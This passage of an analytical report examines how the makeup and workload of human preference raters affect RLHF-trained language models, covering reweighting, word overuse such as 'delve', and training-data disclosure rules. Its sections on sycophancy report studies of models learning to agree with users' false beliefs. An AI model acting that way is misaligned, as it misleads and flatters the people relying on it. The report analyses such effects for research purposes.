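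Two human experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's judgements and agreed with it 85% of the time. If the judge's errors were random, they would make the group differences look smaller than they are. For example, if it wrongly marked 15% of the unaware responses as aware and missed 15% of the aware ones, the measured difference would be 70% of the true one (1 − 0.15 − 0.15), so a measured 0.049 would mean a true difference of 0.07.

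Errors that favour one group's taste are a bigger problem. Suppose liberals and conservatives have different ideas of emotional awareness and GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect the liberals' idea. The model trained on liberals' ratings would score higher even if conservatives thought the other model was more aware. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It compared language models' content moderation judgements with people's. When the two sets of judgements came from different datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. When they came from the same dataset, the pattern varied between models.

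A better test would have people from both groups judge both models' outputs without knowing which model produced them. If each group preferred the model trained on its own members' ratings, the models would have learned a difference in taste between the groups. If both groups preferred the same model, the ratings used to train it were probably just better training data.

### Handling disagreement between raters

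Ali and colleagues also trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings, all from the same people:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that majority voting suppresses minority views and weakens training. However, averaging also removes disagreement (ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3), and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating.

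A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and five categories. If the raters choose 2, 3 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority voting would then often mean picking one person's rating, and it did give similar results to the method that always does so. Requiring full agreement discarded most of the data, which could explain its poor result on its own. Developers still have a good reason to avoid majority votes on fine-grained scales, but these results don't show that preserving minority opinions makes a model less toxic.

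### Training on a group's most common answers

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) produced larger group differences by building the preference data from opinion surveys. They took answers to Pew survey questions from 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In every training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one.

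The researchers trained four open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Before training, a model's favoured answer matched a given group's most common one 29.1% of the time. After DPO, it matched the target group 40.6% of the time and another group 28.0% of the time. Just telling the model which group to represent gave 30.2% and 28.2%. Preference training can make a model's answers more like a particular group's, and does so far more effectively than a demographic label in the prompt.

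But this method exaggerates the differences between groups. Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another support a policy, and the rest oppose it. The groups differ by only 4 percentage points, yet every training pair on that question would mark support as the preferred answer for the first group and opposition as the preferred answer for the second. Zhao and colleagues also left out questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer. Real raters would have disagreed within each group and often agreed across groups, so models trained on their labels would probably have differed much less.

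Training on political opinions also affected unrelated conversations. Zhao and colleagues gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Training on Republicans' answers made all four models less validating towards the writer, and training on Democrats' answers made three of the four more validating. The researchers point out that the models may have picked up opinions about families and relationships rather than a general habit of flattery. They trained each version only once, and suggest using random groups of respondents as a control in future work.

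### Raters and the word "delve"

The best-known claim about raters' influence is that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because the people who rated their answers liked those words. Technology companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia, and some commentators have suggested that these words are more common in the English spoken there.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just copying its training data. They were also not especially common in any regional variety of English, although most of the regional collections were small for studying rare words, at about a million words each. An experiment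 on whether people preferred abstracts containing the words was inconclusive.

Juzek and Ward ran a better experiment the following year. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the other had also gone through instruction and preference training. "Underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base version's text and 125 times in the other's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.

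They then showed people 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, where one abstract contained many more of the words that the trained version favoured. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, 90% of them from Africa. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

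Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent. They also fitted a multilevel model with terms for participants and items, which gave an average of 52.4% and a z-score of 33. That z-score compares the average with 0% rather than with 50%, an even split. The implied standard error is 1.6 percentage points, about twice what independent choices would give, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5%. The preference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

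The experiment also can't show that raters' nationality matters, because nobody from the Global North took part. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the cause is the raters' demographics or the task. People skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality wherever they live. Age is another possibility, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots.

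One result goes against the explanation. In pairs where one version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose the version with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that people have learned to distrust the word, as seems to have happened with "delve". If so, we may learn little from experiments run now about the tastes of the raters who labelled the original data.

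### How training enlarges a small preference

A preference of 52.4% sounds too weak to matter, but training can enlarge it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is

Δr = log(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

In the idealised formula for RLHF given earlier, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr). The number β is 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another gives

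final odds = starting odds × exp(Δr/λ)

The multiplier is exp(0.96), or 2.6, when λ = 0.1, and exp(1.92), or 6.8, when λ = 0.05. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same multiplier for shifts in preference caused by raters' working conditions. The table shows how often the trained model would give the preferred answer if the two answers started out equally likely.

| Share of raters preferring the answer | Reward gap | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
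|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 52.4% | 72% | 87% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% |

Training amplifies small differences between pools of raters in the same way. If one pool preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time and another 47.6%, models trained on their labels at λ = 0.1 would choose that version 72% and 28% of the time, respectively, so a gap of about 5 percentage points in the labels would become one of 44 points in the outputs.

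The change in probability also depends on the starting probability. If the original model gave an answer only 1% of the time, multiplying its odds by 6.8 would raise that to about 6.5%.

This calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly, that training reaches the ideal end point, and that the two answers receive the same reward in every other respect. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the answer with the favoured words were slightly less accurate and lost 0.2 of reward, the net gap would be −0.104, and training at λ = 0.1 would cut its odds by about two thirds. A small preference therefore matters most when the answers are otherwise about equally good, which is often the case when they differ only in wording.

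The input is also uncertain. At λ = 0.1, its confidence interval of 49.3% to 55.5% gives multipliers from about 0.76 to 9, so the words could become slightly rarer or much more common. The multipliers also do not apply directly to single words, because each pair of abstracts differed in many words.

### Amplification of sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same process for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the user. They prove that the change in this share after idealised training is

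change = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average among correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common if M₁ exceeds M₀. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief will change little unless the difference in rewards is large, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

When optimisation is weak, whether agreeing or correcting answers become more common depends only on which kind has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because exp(βr) weights the highest rewards heavily. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can then make agreement more common, even though correcting answers score better on average.

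Shapira and colleagues also work out which preferences among raters produce a higher average reward for agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, agreement earns more reward on average when the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. Suppose they win 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They win 54% of the votes overall, yet the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction on average.

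One study tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, agreement became more common as the highest-scoring response was picked from a larger number of candidates, while on the rest it became less common.

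This supports the account of how optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward model, but the experiment did not trace the bias to particular raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will reward agreement with it. They did not test this, but a developer could do so by having the people who wrote a set of prompts and a random set of other people rate the same answers.

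### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as rival explanations

A model can also acquire its values and habits before any rater compares its answers. Christian and colleagues traced the gap in values between Llama and Gemma reward models back to the original language models. In their own training runs, switching preference datasets had little effect on the gap. The gap was also striking in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although the training method may have helped preserve it.

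The starting model affects the final one both by shaping the reward model and by supplying the starting probabilities. Suppose one base model gives an answer with odds of 1 to 9 and another gives it with even odds. If both train against the same reward with the same penalty, the formula multiplies both odds by the same number, so the second model's odds remain nine times as high. Someone comparing the two chatbots could easily mistake this difference for an effect of their raters.

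Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually comes between pretraining and preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' values, while preference training on widely used datasets changed them very little. Preference training did shift the models' values when it used artificial data in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed clearly different values. This fits the large effects that Zhao and colleagues obtained from sharply opposed answers. The findings also suggest that the people who write or select the example answers may influence a model's values more than the raters who compare its outputs.

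These alternatives weaken some of the evidence about raters more than the rest. Pretraining can't explain the differences that Ali and colleagues measured, because both models in each comparison started from the same original model. It also can't alone explain why Llama used "underscore" so much more after its later training. But that training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward attribute the change to preference training mainly because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes word overuse. Comparing the model immediately before and after preference training would be a better test.

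## Designs and disclosures that limit rater effects

A developer who suspects that raters have biased a model toward long answers could hire more raters, recruit different ones or rewrite their instructions. Each option addresses a different cause, so the developer needs to know which cause is responsible for the bias.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More raters, each with a capped workload | Chance error from rater variance | Pool bias |
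| Recruitment quotas | Bias from the wrong mix of groups | Bias from hiring unusual members of each group |
| Reweighting | The same bias as quotas | The same bias as quotas, plus more chance error |
| Clearer instructions | Different readings of the same criterion | Pool bias, plus the views of whoever wrote the instructions |

### Workload caps

Suppose 10 of 100 raters give 600 labels each and the other 90 give 20 each. If ρ is 0.04, the 7,800 labels have an effective sample size of about 400. Capping each rater at 100 labels would leave only 2,800 labels but raise the effective sample size to about 960. The smaller dataset gives a better estimate of the pool's average taste because ten people no longer supply three quarters of the labels.

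A developer who has already paid for all 7,800 labels can keep them and give each of rater i's labels a weight of 1/[1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ], which raises the effective sample size to about 1,260. Weighting also preserves the information in busy raters' labels about questions on which everyone agrees, such as which answer is correct. For new data, a cap on labels per rater is better than weighting, because the money saved can pay for more raters.

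### Quotas and reweighting

Quotas are hard to fill. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate country studies so that countries with the most active workforces would not dominate the sample. They also bought samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, which were available only for the United States and the United Kingdom. Even these samples were somewhat skewed, and the full dataset still over-represents White, Western and educated people.

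Reweighting corrects the pool's mix of raters after the ratings are collected. Each rater in group g receives the weight q_g/p_g, the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the earlier example, one group chooses the longer answer 58% of the time and makes up 80% of the pool but half the population. The other group chooses it 52% of the time. The weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 move the pool's average from 56.8% to the population's 55%.

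The cost is precision. If every rater's own average has variance V, the weighted average has variance VΣw²/(Σw)², so

effective number of raters = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 800 raters in the first group and 200 in the second, weighting the groups equally gives an effective sample of 640 raters. At 67 comparisons each, the standard error rises from 0.36 to 0.44 percentage points, a small increase compared with the 1.8-point bias that weighting removes. With only 20 raters, it would rise from 2.5 to 3.1 points, and the extra chance error would cancel the benefit. Recruiting 500 people from each group avoids this loss of precision.

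Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether this kind of correction carries through to a trained model. Their method copies labels from under-represented groups until the proportions match the population. In their simulation, half the population was less likely to call a tweet offensive (type A) and half was more likely (type B), but each tweet had six labels from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B, a ratio of 1 to 2, so the method copies each type B label once. Each tweet then has 12 labels, though by the formula above they carry only as much information as eight.

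The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 tweets. With unbalanced labels, its predicted probabilities were further from the population's when the two types of annotator differed more. With the copied labels, they stayed about as close to the population's as with a representative pool. Accuracy hardly differed between the datasets, because a prediction can be several points off and still be on the correct side of 50%. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction did not help on the full test set, although it looked more promising on tweets the annotators disagreed about.

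An error in probabilities can matter in preference training even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. In the idealised formula for RLHF with λ = 0.1, a pool that prefers the longer answer 56.8% of the time produces a model that gives the longer answer 94% of the time. With the corrected figure of 55%, the model gives it 88% of the time.

The simulation's assumptions favoured reweighting, because annotators differed only by group and those in each group were typical of it. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if it uses characteristics related to the labels. Demographics only weakly predict individual raters' labels, so weighting by age and gender may correct little of a pool's bias. Eckman and colleagues recommend first identifying the characteristics that affect both people's willingness to do rating work and the labels they give.

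### Clearer instructions and more varied answers

Precise definitions help when raters want the same thing but interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. If they want different things, the definitions only hide the disagreement, so a developer should first run the split test and interviews suggested earlier.

Even well-chosen, well-instructed raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and classified the answers by the values they expressed. In sets of four answers sampled in the ordinary way, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, the figure was 60%.

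They then tried to train models toward particular values, using an AI judge to choose the preferred answers. With ordinary answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing the target value about half the time, no better than chance. With the varied answers, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the exact win rates may be too high, but this applies to both kinds of answers. A developer who spends heavily on a diverse pool of raters but shows them near-identical answers is probably wasting the money.

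### How the choice of raters changes who is well served

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to study what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. From the census-matched samples, they repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and each group picked the model that its members rated highest on average. They also drew groups of 100 made up of only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over. They measured how well the chosen model suited the whole sample and the people outside those groups.

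Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly, as expected from rater variance. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the US sample, for example, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100.

Less expectedly, groups of 100 White people appeared to choose better for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not White. This is possibly because a more uniform group settles more reliably on the majority's favourite. If so, choosing only White participants reduced chance error but added a bias against a minority that did not show up in the population average.

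The groups in this analysis chose among 21 finished models, so the analysis does not measure how much their preferences would change a model in training. It does show that any single model has limited appeal. Participants usually saw four answers to their opening prompt, and even the most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the time.

### Deciding whose feedback to buy

Developers increasingly combine cheap AI labels with a limited number of human ones. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, an October paper, ask which people's labels to buy when the AI predicts some people's preferences worse than others'. Their method estimates the error in each AI label as

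s = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

where p is the probability that a small model gives to one of the answers, and q is the average probability from three stronger models. If the small model says 0.9 and the stronger ones say 0.5, s is 0.41. If they all say 0.9, it is 0.09. The method buys the label with the largest expected benefit, counting s for more when the person belongs to a group the developer has chosen to prioritise or is currently predicted badly. It then updates that person's score and repeats.

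On four collections of simulated people, obtaining 20% of the labels this way and training on the mixture gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using the true label for every comparison. Choosing the same number of labels at random did worse.

The choice of whom to prioritise greatly affected the labels but had very little effect on the trained models. Doubling the weight on a tenth of the people gave them over a third of the budget and raised the accuracy score of their labels by 9 to 10 points out of 100. Across four priority settings, the models' scores for people seen in training varied by at most 0.13 points, while the method's advantage over random buying was at least 0.37 points.

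This is a reason not to judge a remedy only by its effect on the labels. But the simulation differs from ordinary preference training because its preferences were synthetic and the trained model received a description of each person, which let it learn different tastes for different people. A chatbot trained on a single average taste would have to trade one group's preferences against another's.

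The method also depends on the stronger models detecting the small model's mistakes. If every model is confidently wrong about the same people, s stays low and the developer never buys those people's labels. Ding and colleagues prove that their procedure is optimal for the estimated benefits, so the proof does not rule out this failure.

### Does reducing rater effects erase minority views?

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as error, because a minority's judgement may be better informed. The objection is strong against screening out raters who disagree with the developer and against majority voting, since both directly remove minority views. It is weak against a workload cap, which removes nobody's view and stops the ten busiest raters in a pool of 100 from outvoting the other 90, some of whom may belong to a minority.

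A representative pool of raters does not protect minorities. If 90% of raters prefer one answer and 10% prefer the other, the idealised trained model at λ = 0.1 would almost never give the minority's answer, because training fits one reward to everyone and then optimises hard for it.

One way to limit rater effects is to model raters separately. Fleisig and colleagues built a system for offensive text that predicts which group a comment targets and how individual raters would judge it. It combines these predictions to estimate how members of the targeted group would judge the comment, even if few of them are in the rater pool. This approach needs information about the raters, and adding terms for individual raters has so far barely improved predictions of ordinary preference labels. Someone also has to decide whose predicted judgement counts for which prompts.

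The other reply is to choose the target population openly. Suppose a joke concerns disabled people, who make up 10% of the population. If 70% of them and 30% of everyone else call it harmful, the population average is 34%, but giving the two groups equal weight produces 50%. Which figure is unbiased depends on whose judgement the developer says the model should follow, and publishing both would show how much that choice matters. Reweighting a representative pool to give the groups equal weight would cut the effective number of raters by 64%, so recruiting more disabled raters is better.

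Separate models seem most useful where different users can receive different answers, such as longer or shorter emails. A content rule that applies to everyone requires a single decision, so it is more honest to choose the population of raters openly. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about individual disagreements before combining them, which helps in both cases.

### AI judges

Replacing people with one AI judge removes differences between raters by leaving only one rater. In the running example, one person picked at random to label everything would typically be 10 percentage points away from the population's average taste for length. With 1,000 people, chance error would shrink to well under one point. An AI judge's tastes, like those of a single person, are not offset by other raters, but nobody can calculate its likely distance from the average this way because it is not a random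 member of the public.

Using several judges helps only if they differ. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from many developers, yet their English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. A panel of such models might agree closely and share a large bias. This evidence is indirect, because a model may not judge other answers by the values it expresses in its own. When told which value to look for, the researchers' GPT-4o judge identified the answer that expressed it 80% to 91% of the time.

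AI judges suit some of the rater roles that Coyne distinguishes better than others. They are an improvement when the raters' job is to apply the developer's written rules, provided they apply those rules consistently. They are not legitimate representatives of the public when that is the raters' role, and prompting them to answer as members of a particular group has worked poorly.

The fit can also be uneven across people. Before any human labels were added, the small model in Ding and colleagues' African collection scored 82 out of 100 on average but 77 for the tenth of people it predicted worst. Running an AI judge on thousands of pairs that people have already judged costs little, so a developer can measure its bias by group and feature, and should do so before relying on it.

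### A one-page disclosure

Outsiders could judge most of these risks from a single page of aggregate figures. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Number of raters | 1,000 people from three vendors gave 60,000 preference labels |
| Workload | Median 52 labels, maximum 150, m* = 80 |
| Assignment rule | Random within each language |
| Overlap | Ten people judged each of 600 pairs, and one person judged each of the others |
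| Rater variance | ρ for length: 0.04 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.045) |
| Pool and target population | Target: adults in the US and India. Men: 62% of the pool, 50% of the target |
| Accuracy on held-out raters | 69%, against 71% for training raters on the same new pairs |
| AI judges | 40% of all training labels, with the judge's name and version |

The m* of 80 and ρ of 0.04 give a design effect of about 4.2, so the 60,000 labels carry no more information about the pool's preference for length than 14,400 independent labels would. The assignment rule helps a reader judge whether the ρ is reliable. The gap between 71% and 69% suggests that the reward model learned a little that was specific to its raters. The surplus of men is a reason to check for pool bias, which the held-out test would not detect.

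The developer should name the features before collecting the labels. Otherwise it could report only those on which raters happened to agree. Length, formatting, refusals and agreement with the user would be a sensible minimum. With few raters, the width of the interval around the estimate of ρ matters more than the estimate itself.

### What developers disclose now

Academic datasets come closest to providing this page. Zhang and colleagues published a table comparing three preference datasets by number of raters, median workload, raters per prompt and demographic balance. Because Community Alignment gives each rater a code, outsiders can calculate ρ and accuracy on held-out raters. PRISM comes with a data statement, a format that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for documenting a dataset, including who annotated it. Such formats describe the annotators well but don't include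 ρ or a test on held-out raters.

Companies reveal far less. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, down significantly from a year earlier. The previous edition, Bommasani and colleagues' *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), listed data labour among the areas where nearly all developers remained opaque. California now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised.

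The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explicitly covers alignment and fine-tuning. But human labels fall under "other sources of data", where the provider ticks yes or no and adds a narrative description. The template has no field for the number of raters, their workload or how many people judged each item. It calls for more detail about AI feedback, including the names of any models on the market that supplied it.

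OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes human-made data in only two sentences. OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, with experienced professionals producing data about knowledge work given as an example. The summary also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, but doesn't indicate whether any of them judged answers. By contrast, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported the approximate number of labelers, their agreement rate and the reward model's accuracy on held-out labelers.

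Other summaries are also vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 checks for grading them. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's Claude models had a C and a D+. The small French developer Pleias earned an A+ for both, so the template can be filled in well. Even a perfect grade would reveal little about raters, because only 28 of the 242 checks concern synthetic data and other sources combined.

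The template is mainly meant to help people enforce copyright and data-protection rights, which explains its emphasis on websites and datasets. It is also meant to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, and a few figures about raters would help them do that. The Commission can revise the template as practice develops. Until then, providers may voluntarily add these figures about raters in the comment boxes.

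### Protecting raters' privacy

Measuring rater effects requires linking labels to information about the raters, some of which is sensitive. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted raters' demographics from their answers to survey questions about which online forums they used and whether they had seen toxic content. The predictions were correct 47% of the time for race and 63% of the time for gender, which they describe as substantially better than random. Leaving demographic questions out of a survey therefore does not fully protect raters' privacy.

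Full profiles are riskier still because they can come close to identifying individual raters, as in the Stanford toxicity data. Weights can also reveal a rater's group, as a weight of 2.5 beside a label does in the reweighting example. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing either the characteristics or the weights may breach confidentiality.

Every item on the proposed page is an aggregate, so a developer can publish it without releasing any individual's labels. The comparison of the rater pool with the population needs the most care. The developer can report one characteristic at a time, add combinations of characteristics only where they include enough people (at least ten, say), and merge smaller categories. Successive versions should use the same categories and round the counts. Otherwise, if one person joined the pool between versions, subtracting one table from the other would reveal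 that person's profile.

Some analyses, such as fitting random slopes or searching for missing combinations of groups, need individual records. Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM's records for personal information and released them with coded identifiers, under terms that forbid identifying participants. They acknowledge that risks remain. A company with more sensitive records could let outside researchers run their analyses on its systems and take away only the results. Raters should know about either arrangement before they agree to answer questions about themselves, partly because people who distrust the purpose may give false answers, which would distort the weights as well as the analyses.
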